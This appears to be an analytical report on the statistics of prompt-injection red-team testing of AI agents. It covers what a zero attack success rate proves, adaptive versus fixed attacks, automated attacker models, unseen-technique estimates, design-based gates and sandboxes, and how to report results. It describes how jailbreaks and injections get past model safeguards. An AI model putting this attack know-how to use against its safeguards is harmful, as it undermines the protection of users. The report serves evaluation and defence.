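Nasr and colleagues found that a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompt injection defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. They also held a competition with over 500 participants. In one comparison, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

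Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, but they chose them to cover different techniques, not as a random sample of published defences. If the sample had been random, the exact bound would show with 95% confidence that at least 78% of published defences can be broken (0.05^(1/12)). They also tested each defence in isolation, whereas a commercial product may combine several with a model trained to resist attacks. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their results are strong evidence that a defence with a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can have a very high one against other attacks, but they don't provide a rate to assume for the next defence.

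A stronger attacker can change the result as much as an adaptive one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models. On a copy of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red broke the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human participants had broken it in 13%. An early version also discovered a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Suites built before that discovery could have included this class only by chance.

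### Suites used to repair the system

Suppose a developer runs 720 attacks, sees 20 succeed, and keeps changing the system until all 720 fail. This stopping rule makes the final count zero whether the system has become much harder to attack or blocks only those 720 texts, so the likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is 1. The binomial bound doesn't apply, because the attacks are no longer a random sample for the repaired system.

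Setting aside a random part of the suite before the repair only partly solves the problem, because the attacks set aside may resemble those the developer studied. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured this effect with a classifier that sorts prompts as malicious or harmless. When Akhi trained it on a random 90% of the training prompts and tested it on the other 10%, roughly 420 prompts, it made no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate should have been below about 0.7%. Akhi then kept three types of attack out of training, such as attacks in disguised or encoded text. On a test set in which these types made up most of the attacks, the classifier was wrong 24.5% of the time.

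The random split was so easy partly because Akhi had generated the prompts from templates. About 70% of the test prompts in that split began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

Adding only 24 examples of two of the missing types to the training set raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. This is an improvement for those types, and it shows why developers should repair the weaknesses they find. But even this few examples can make a type of attack familiar to the system, and the remaining attacks of that type then can't measure how it handles something new.

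### Holding out whole families of attacks

A better test withholds some families of attack from everyone who trains or repairs the system. Each held-out family counts as a single trial of how well the protection extends to new families. If none succeeds, three families give an upper bound of 63% on the share of new families that would succeed, ten give 25.9%, and 59 give 5%. Even these weak bounds require the held-out families to be a random sample of those an attacker might use.

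Anthropic reports that in Apollo Research's work on auto mode, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% over the held-out attacks and the ones Apollo had shared. The 7% therefore includes attacks that the developers had already studied. In the held-out set, the new version caught half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed and missed 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of that set, the new version missed about 8% of it. Most of the improvement seems to extend to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, but both sets came from Apollo and may share techniques.

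Testing in held-out environments is a weaker check than testing with held-out attackers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against it. In the Trajectory Labs test, 19.03% of attack attempts with full access succeeded against the same model. Someone who had seen only the 0.05% figure would have had no reason to expect such a high rate, although we can't tell how much of the gap comes from training against GPT-Red, because the tests used different types of injection, tasks and definitions of success.

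A related problem is that attacks tuned on an older model, like those in the Trajectory Labs test, may not be the most effective ones against a newer model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to study how well attacks carry over between them. Some differed only in the random seed of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. When they compared pairs of these models, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs.

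The same study found that attacks carry over quite well from one model to another on average. When the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model were tried on another, pretrained separately on the same data, the second model was only about 7% less vulnerable. A suite tuned on an older model can therefore estimate a new model's average vulnerability fairly well and still miss its worst weakness. The models studied had at most a billion parameters and answered questions without acting as agents, so the percentages may not apply to Claude.

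### Running independent adaptive campaigns

In an adaptive campaign, attackers search for the system's own weaknesses, so the test comes closer to the worst case than a fixed suite can. If each campaign counts as one trial, the resulting bound applies only to attackers with similar skill, budget and knowledge of the system.

The GPT-Red comparison shows how much the attacker's skill matters. A team that breaks a given system in 13% of scenarios has a 25% chance of failing in all of ten independent scenarios, compared with about one in 90 million for a team that breaks it in 84%. Zero successes by the first team is therefore weak evidence that the second would also fail.

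The strongest available attacker can be less informative than a weaker one if the model was trained on its attacks. GPT-Red broke nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, so its failure against a model that had never trained on its attacks would be impressive. Its failure against GPT-5.6 Sol is less informative because OpenAI had trained that model to resist it. A developer needs at least one capable team whose attacks were not used in training, and that team should know how the defence works.

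### Estimating how many techniques remain unseen

Testers can estimate how much of an attack population their list of techniques misses. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If testers collect n attacks at random and f₁ techniques appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next attack uses an unseen technique is

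f₁/n.

Techniques seen once were nearly missed, so a large number of them suggests that many others were missed altogether.

Suppose the organisers of a public competition collect 400 attacks from participants working independently, then sort them into 30 techniques. Eight of the techniques appear once and four appear twice.

1. The estimated share of attacks that use unseen techniques is 8/400, or 2%.
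2. With f₂ as the number of techniques seen twice, the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n = √(8 + 8)/400, or 1%. This formula is one of those that Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compared in simulations.
3. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0 to 4%.

If a developer builds a suite from these 30 techniques and no attack succeeds, up to about 4% of attacks like those in the competition could still use a technique the suite lacks.

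If the developer had instead run all 400 competition attacks and every one had failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.75% on the success rate. That bound already allows for unseen techniques, because attacks that use them belong to the population the 400 came from. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore useful mainly when testers build a suite from a list of known techniques instead of sampling attacks directly.

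#### What the estimate leaves out

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes f₁/n as an upper bound for deciding when to release software, but it is an upper bound only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value 7.7%, yet the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs an interval like the one above.

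They also stress that the estimate's meaning depends on who does the sampling. User reports give the chance that the next user meets a new defect, while inputs from an automated testing tool give the chance that the tool finds one. An attack generator that keeps reusing a few tricks, as He and colleagues found in published tools, will produce almost no techniques that appear only once. The estimate will be close to zero because the generator has stopped finding new techniques, even if attackers are still finding them. Böhme limits such estimates to attackers who use a similar tool and have no more resources than the tester.

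The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort the attacks. It is 100% if they treat every attack as its own technique and zero if they label them all "prompt injection". A technique seen only once isn't well tested, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to cover situations seen too rarely for a reliable judgement, as well as unseen ones.

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the number of unseen attack techniques from the overlap between two teams' findings. If one team finds 20 techniques, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions an earlier use of this method to judge how complete a security audit of language models was. It warns that the method breaks down when the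 lists depend on each other, and that it rests on an assumption the data can't test. Two red teams that have read the same papers will overlap more than independent teams would, so the estimate of missing techniques will be too low.

None of these estimates covers an attacker who deliberately avoids known techniques. A technique that accounts for 2% of attacks today can account for nearly all of them once attackers learn that it works.

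### Guarantees from the system's design

Some protections work whatever the attack text contains. For example, if an agent has no network connection, no prompt can make it send a file over the network. Such protections also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, provided the restriction works as intended and the harm depends on the blocked action.

Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared a design-based defence of this sort with one that used a prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions and a filter that blocked suspicious keywords. In the design-based defence, a gate refused risky actions unless the platform itself had recorded the user's confirmation, and a second check restricted details such as who could receive a payment. Yin tested both defences on 30 malicious scenarios with 12 attack variants each, 20 harmless tasks, and then two outside benchmarks, AgentDojo and JADE.

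| Measure | No defence | Prompt and filter | Design-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Yin's scenarios (360 cases) | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks completed (20) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Attack success, AgentDojo banking (576 cases) | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Useful work completed, AgentDojo banking | 86.6% | 87.7% | 79.7% |
| Attack success, JADE (16 cases) | 87.5% | 6.2% | 0% |

Both defences stopped every attack in Yin's own scenarios, but the prompt-based one also blocked all useful work, which makes attacks easy to stop. With the design-based defence, the model still proposed the harmful action in about half of the attack cases, and the gate blocked it each time. The prompt-based defence depended on the model's own behaviour. The model proposed the harmful action in 23% of cases, mostly without the details needed to carry it out.

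The experiment is small, and Yin built the scenarios and both defences. Most results come from one model, and the 6.2% on JADE is one success in 16 cases. The prompt-based defence didn't block useful work on AgentDojo, so the total loss of usefulness is specific to Yin's scenarios. Yin predicts that a strong enough attack would defeat the model's refusals, but seven rounds of adaptive attacks against the hardened prompt alone failed to.

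The design-based defence also had gaps. All three successful attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks changed a password, an action whose details the gate didn't check. The gate also blocked some legitimate payments to people missing from its approved list, and on AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks it gave no clear reduction in successful attacks. A design-level guarantee thus depends on which actions the restriction covers rather than which attacks the suite contained. Developers can determine that coverage by examining the design, but they still need tests to find omissions such as the password change.

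After the attack on auto mode, Rehberger recommended running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Willison agreed that this is the only safe way to run them if they might attract an attacker's attention. A sandbox limits the damage from many kinds of attack, but it can't protect data that the agent needs for its work and is allowed to send.

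### The uses of a static zero

A static suite is still useful if the claim is limited to the attacks the testers ran. Many attackers copy published attacks because this is easier than inventing new ones, and a zero on a good collection of known attacks shows that copying them rarely works. An attacker who had only the Trajectory Labs collection would have had some success against Codex and little or none against Claude Code in auto mode.

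Static suites are also good at detecting regressions, where a new version loses protection that an earlier version had. If an update raised the success rate of the tested attacks from almost zero to 1%, repeating 720 independent attempts would almost certainly reveal the change. A rise to only 0.1% would go unnoticed about half the time. Developers can still use a suite for this after using it for repairs, because they are checking whether the old attacks work again.

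Blocking known attacks also means that attackers need more skill, time or money to succeed. Rehberger is an experienced specialist, and Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing budgets. Many criminals have neither the skill nor the money, and even those with both may prefer an easier target. A count of zero doesn't measure how much harder an attack has become. Testers can measure this in a fresh adaptive campaign by recording the hours and computing time they use before their first success, or the total if nothing works.

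## Reporting a zero and judging a published one

A reader needs a few facts about the test to calculate an upper bound for a published zero, and the testers already have most of them. The table lists the minimum needed and shows what Anthropic's announcement gives for the Trajectory Labs test.

| What to state | Trajectory Labs test, as published |
|---|---|
| System version, settings and safeguards | Claude Code v2.1.205 in auto mode at "high" reasoning effort, without the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension |
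| Source of the attacks | Attackers optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7; Anthropic had not seen the scenarios |
| Whether the attacks adapted to the system | No |
| Trial unit | One attempt |
| Scenarios and runs per scenario | 72 and 10 |
| Exact counts | 0 of 720 for each of three models |
| Success criterion | Irreversible actions that could harm the user |
| Judge and its sensitivity | Missing |
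| Positive control | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex (partial) |
| Upper bound, with confidence level and sidedness | Missing |
| Bound adjusted for clustering | Missing |

Readers can calculate both missing bounds from the counts, but only the testers can supply the judge's sensitivity. The version number matters because products change quickly. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic review the week before the announcement, which could change the Codex results.

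It matters which model the attacks were tuned on, because attacks don't transfer equally well between models in both directions. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports follow-up tests by the organisers of the public competition with 464 participants, in which attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. If Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to attack than the newer models, attacks tuned on it would be weaker against them than attacks tuned on the newer models.

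### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a longer template of 22 fields, which a developer would fill in once per model and category of harm. Many take almost no work because the developer already knows the category, the attack procedure, the trial unit, the numbers of trials and successes, and the number of responses per prompt. The developer can calculate the exact bound from these.

Other fields need extra tests. A positive control gives q₁, the success rate against an unsafe system. Held-out attack families show how well the protection extends to new techniques, and reworded attacks show whether it depends on phrasing.

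The template also calls for the intra-cluster correlation (ρ), either estimated from the run or given as an upper limit. After a run without successes, the developer has to use a value from another source or give a range. Kaur suggests two methods for the clustering-adjusted bound. One, a regression method called generalised estimating equations, has no finite solution when every attack fails. The other, the beta-binomial model, still works, provided the developer reports the assumed value of ρ.

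A few fields are rarely obtainable:

- **The success rate against an acceptable system (q₀)** requires a system that everyone agrees is safe enough.
- **The evidentiary threshold** requires the developer to publish its prior odds and to say how many needless delays would be as bad as one unsafe release.
- **The distance from real use** requires a large collection of real attacks.
- **The position relative to the limit of affordable testing** depends on the unknown success rate. If a developer suspects that a harm is too rare to test for, Kaur wants it to declare that clean results can't certify that category and to name the evidence it relies on instead.

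The template has no field for the judge's sensitivity or for the system's safeguards, so a developer could complete all 22 fields without disclosing that the judge misses half of all successful attacks. Kaur separately recommends registering the sampling plan and decision criteria before the test, which would let readers check that the published run wasn't the only one of several with no successful attacks.

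### Wording the result

A fair statement of the Trajectory Labs result for one model could read:

> Trajectory Labs made 720 indirect prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code v2.1.205 with auto mode on (72 scenarios, ten runs each) and recorded no successes. The attackers had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the tested system. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.42% for these 72 scenarios and 4.1% for new scenarios of the same kind, assuming the scenarios are independent and the judge missed no successful attacks. The result gives no bound for other kinds of attack or for attackers who adapt to the system.

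A report should state each model's result separately. Pooling the three Claude models would give 0 of 2,160 and an upper bound of 0.14%, but that bound would apply only to their average attack success rate on these scenarios. For new scenarios, the pooled test is hardly more informative than a single model's test, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

"0 of 720" is also better than "0.00%". One success in 720 would have appeared as 0.14%, so the second decimal place suggests more precision than the test had.

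The Decoder's article on Claude Opus 5 claims too much. Its headline says that the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, and the text calls it "nearly immune" in Anthropic's own software. The evidence is zero successes in 129 browser scenarios, which puts an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten runs. "Solved" and "immune" also imply that attacks nobody has tried yet would fail.

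A small slip in wording can also widen a claim. Anthropic announced that no attack succeeded against "any of our models". This is true of the three models in the results, but a reader could take it to include Claude Opus 4.7, for which Anthropic gives no result.

Calling the zero "meaningless" understates the evidence. The same attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex with automatic review. If they succeeded at the same rate against Claude Opus 5, the chance of no successes in 72 independent scenarios would be only 1.3%, even if all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the assumption that makes a lucky zero most likely. The zero would be meaningless only if the test couldn't have recorded a success.

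### Comparing two zeros

Suppose system A withstood 50 independent attempts and system B withstood 720. Both have an observed attack success rate of 0%, but their upper bounds are 5.8% and 0.42%. If attacks on each system succeeded 1% of the time, A would withstand all 50 attempts in 61% of tests, and B would withstand all 720 in fewer than one test in a thousand. We therefore know more about B but have no evidence that it is more secure.

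A Bayesian calculation can hide this. With uniform priors on both success rates, the probability that B has the lower rate is 721/772, or 93%. That figure comes from the prior, which assumes that attacks on an untested system succeed half the time on average. B's estimated rate is further below one half only because B was tested more.

Running both systems through the same suite makes the comparison fairer, but if both score zero, it takes a harder test to distinguish them, and even that only sometimes works. In Anthropic's browser scenarios, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5 with safeguards on. Without safeguards, according to Anthropic's system card, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. These rates show large differences between the models that aren't visible when all three score zero, though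 a customer who always keeps the safeguards on may never notice them.

#### A zero beside a few successes

If two equally secure systems each face the same number of independent attempts, each success is equally likely to occur on either one. The probability that all x successes occur on the same system is therefore 2 × 0.5^x. This is 25% for three successes and 3% for six, so 0 of 720 against 3 of 720 is weak evidence of a difference.

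Overlapping confidence intervals are not evidence that two systems are equally secure. The two-sided 95% interval is 0 to 0.51% for 0 of 720 and 0.31% to 1.8% for 6 of 720. These intervals overlap, even though the direct comparison finds a difference at the 5% level.

With more than two systems, the analyst also has to adjust for the number of comparisons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, an open-source Python package that widens the intervals to make this adjustment and marks which systems are statistically tied.

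Clustering also weakens comparisons. If the attempts were independent, 42 successes against Codex and none against Claude would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. But Anthropic gives no results by scenario, and the successes could have come from as few as five scenarios. If two systems were equally secure and their results differed in five scenarios, the chance that all five differences would favor the same system is 6%. For ten scenarios, it is 0.2%. The systems also ran at different settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high".

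### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each test must measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence compares Generation Exploitation's best-of-392 success rate of 89% with GCG's one-shot rate of 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses its words, and a scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392. GCG searched for 500 steps to find a string of text that would get past the model's safeguards, then took a single response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

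They also tested how well repetition works without a sophisticated attack. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, a now very old model, and sampled 50 responses to each at a highly random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, although the two studies used different judges.

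This kind of mismatch doesn't show when both results are zero. If no attack succeeds on 100 independent requests, the upper bound is 2.95% whether the testers took one response per request or 392. With one response, the bound limits the share of requests on which an attack succeeds in a single try, while with 392 it limits the share on which an attack succeeds within 392 tries, which is much stronger evidence of security.

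#### Differences in what the tests measure

A red-team result lacks measurement validity if the requests don't represent the harm in question. Those 160 requests came from the earlier study, which had labelled them harmful, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model could score zero on such a suite only by refusing many harmless questions.

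It also fails if the judge treats the systems differently. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of error on each. On average, it records a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

Unequal sensitivity can also produce a zero for one system and not the other. Suppose attacks succeed at a true rate of 0.3% on two systems, but the judge detects 40% of successes on the first and 90% on the second. In 720 independent attempts, the first system has a 42% chance of a recorded zero and the second only 14%. False alarms can also distort a comparison by raising the competitor's recorded rate.

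Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. They warn that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records.

### What developers publish

In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials. Kaur plans to publish the full audit separately.

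Anthropic's recent disclosures are more detailed than that, but readers still have to reconstruct some numbers. The Opus 5 system card gives the number of browser scenarios (129), the number of attempts at each (ten), and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. But the published 3.70% doesn't match any whole number of successes in 1,290 attempts, since 47 would be 3.64% and 48 would be 3.72%. The percentage may be rounded, or a few attempts may have dropped out, and an exact count would show which.

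Denominators are even easier to lose when journalists summarise a system card. VentureBeat reported a 0% attack success rate in coding "across 200 attempts" for Claude Opus 4.6, whose card Anthropic released in February 2026. In the later Opus 5 card, the coding test had 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. If the earlier test had the same design, there were no successes in 8,000 attempts. The upper bound on the success rate per attempt is then 0.04% for those scenarios, and the upper bound on the share of new scenarios that would be successfully attacked within 200 attempts is 7.2%. If there were only 200 attempts in total, the upper bound per attempt is 1.5%.

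The same article reports success rates within 200 attempts for a graphical interface, which were 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These are 11/14 and 8/14, rounded, and the Opus 5 card's computer-use test also had 14 scenarios. So the apparently large benefit of the safeguards probably comes from a net change in three scenarios, which could easily be chance.

*Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) gives clearer figures for the public competition. A chart labels each model's success rate with the number of successes out of the total. None of the 13 models scored zero across more than 272,000 attempts in all.

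### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several documents on AI evaluation through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Following them is voluntary, and the main ones cover ordinary benchmarks rather than attacks.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and announced plans for guidelines on other types of evaluation. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, including variation between runs and from the choice of test items. It also recommends that they consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and that they qualify their claims. For a red-team test, results by scenario would let readers estimate ρ from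 any system on which some attacks succeeded.

A second publication, NIST's AI 800-3 (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*), followed in February. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Population accuracy needs a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the population. The two bounds in the model statement above, 0.42% and 4.1%, reflect the same distinction. AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions. It favours generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is, but when all 720 attempts fail, the results contain no information about which scenarios are harder.

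CAISI's most relevant advice for red teams came earlier, in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025. Its staff worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to attack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. They drew three lessons that apply to a zero:

- **Adapt the attacks to the system.** The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A new one, developed on some of the tasks and tested on others, succeeded 81% of the time.
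- **Report each harmful task separately.** Sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files count equally in an average, although the consequences are very different.
- **Try more than once.** Over five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25.

The British institute also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice for outside evaluators but explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. It does recommend checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. After a run with no successful attacks, testers would have to add successful attacks on weaker systems to that sample.

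### Reading a published zero

The table starts from what a published result leaves out. If several rows apply, so do all of their cautious readings.

| Missing | Most cautious reading that remains | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | The testers recorded no success; no bound follows | Exact counts |
| Number of scenarios | The bound covers only the average over the tested scenarios | Scenarios, runs of each, and results by scenario |
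| Evidence that the attacks ran | A broken test could have produced the zero | Traces, and results for a system known to be vulnerable |
| Judge's sensitivity | The bound covers recorded successes, not real ones | The judge's results on hand-labelled successes |
| Source of the attacks | The developer may have trained the system on them | The model used to develop them, and who had seen them |
| Adaptive attacks | The zero gives no bound for an attacker who studies the system | Number of separate campaigns, with their hours and budgets |
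| Version and safeguards | The tested system may differ from the one on sale | Version, settings and active safeguards |
| Result without the safeguard | The safeguard may have added nothing | The same suite with the safeguard off |
| Other runs of the test | This may be the one clean run of many, so the 95% doesn't hold | The plan written before the test, and every result |
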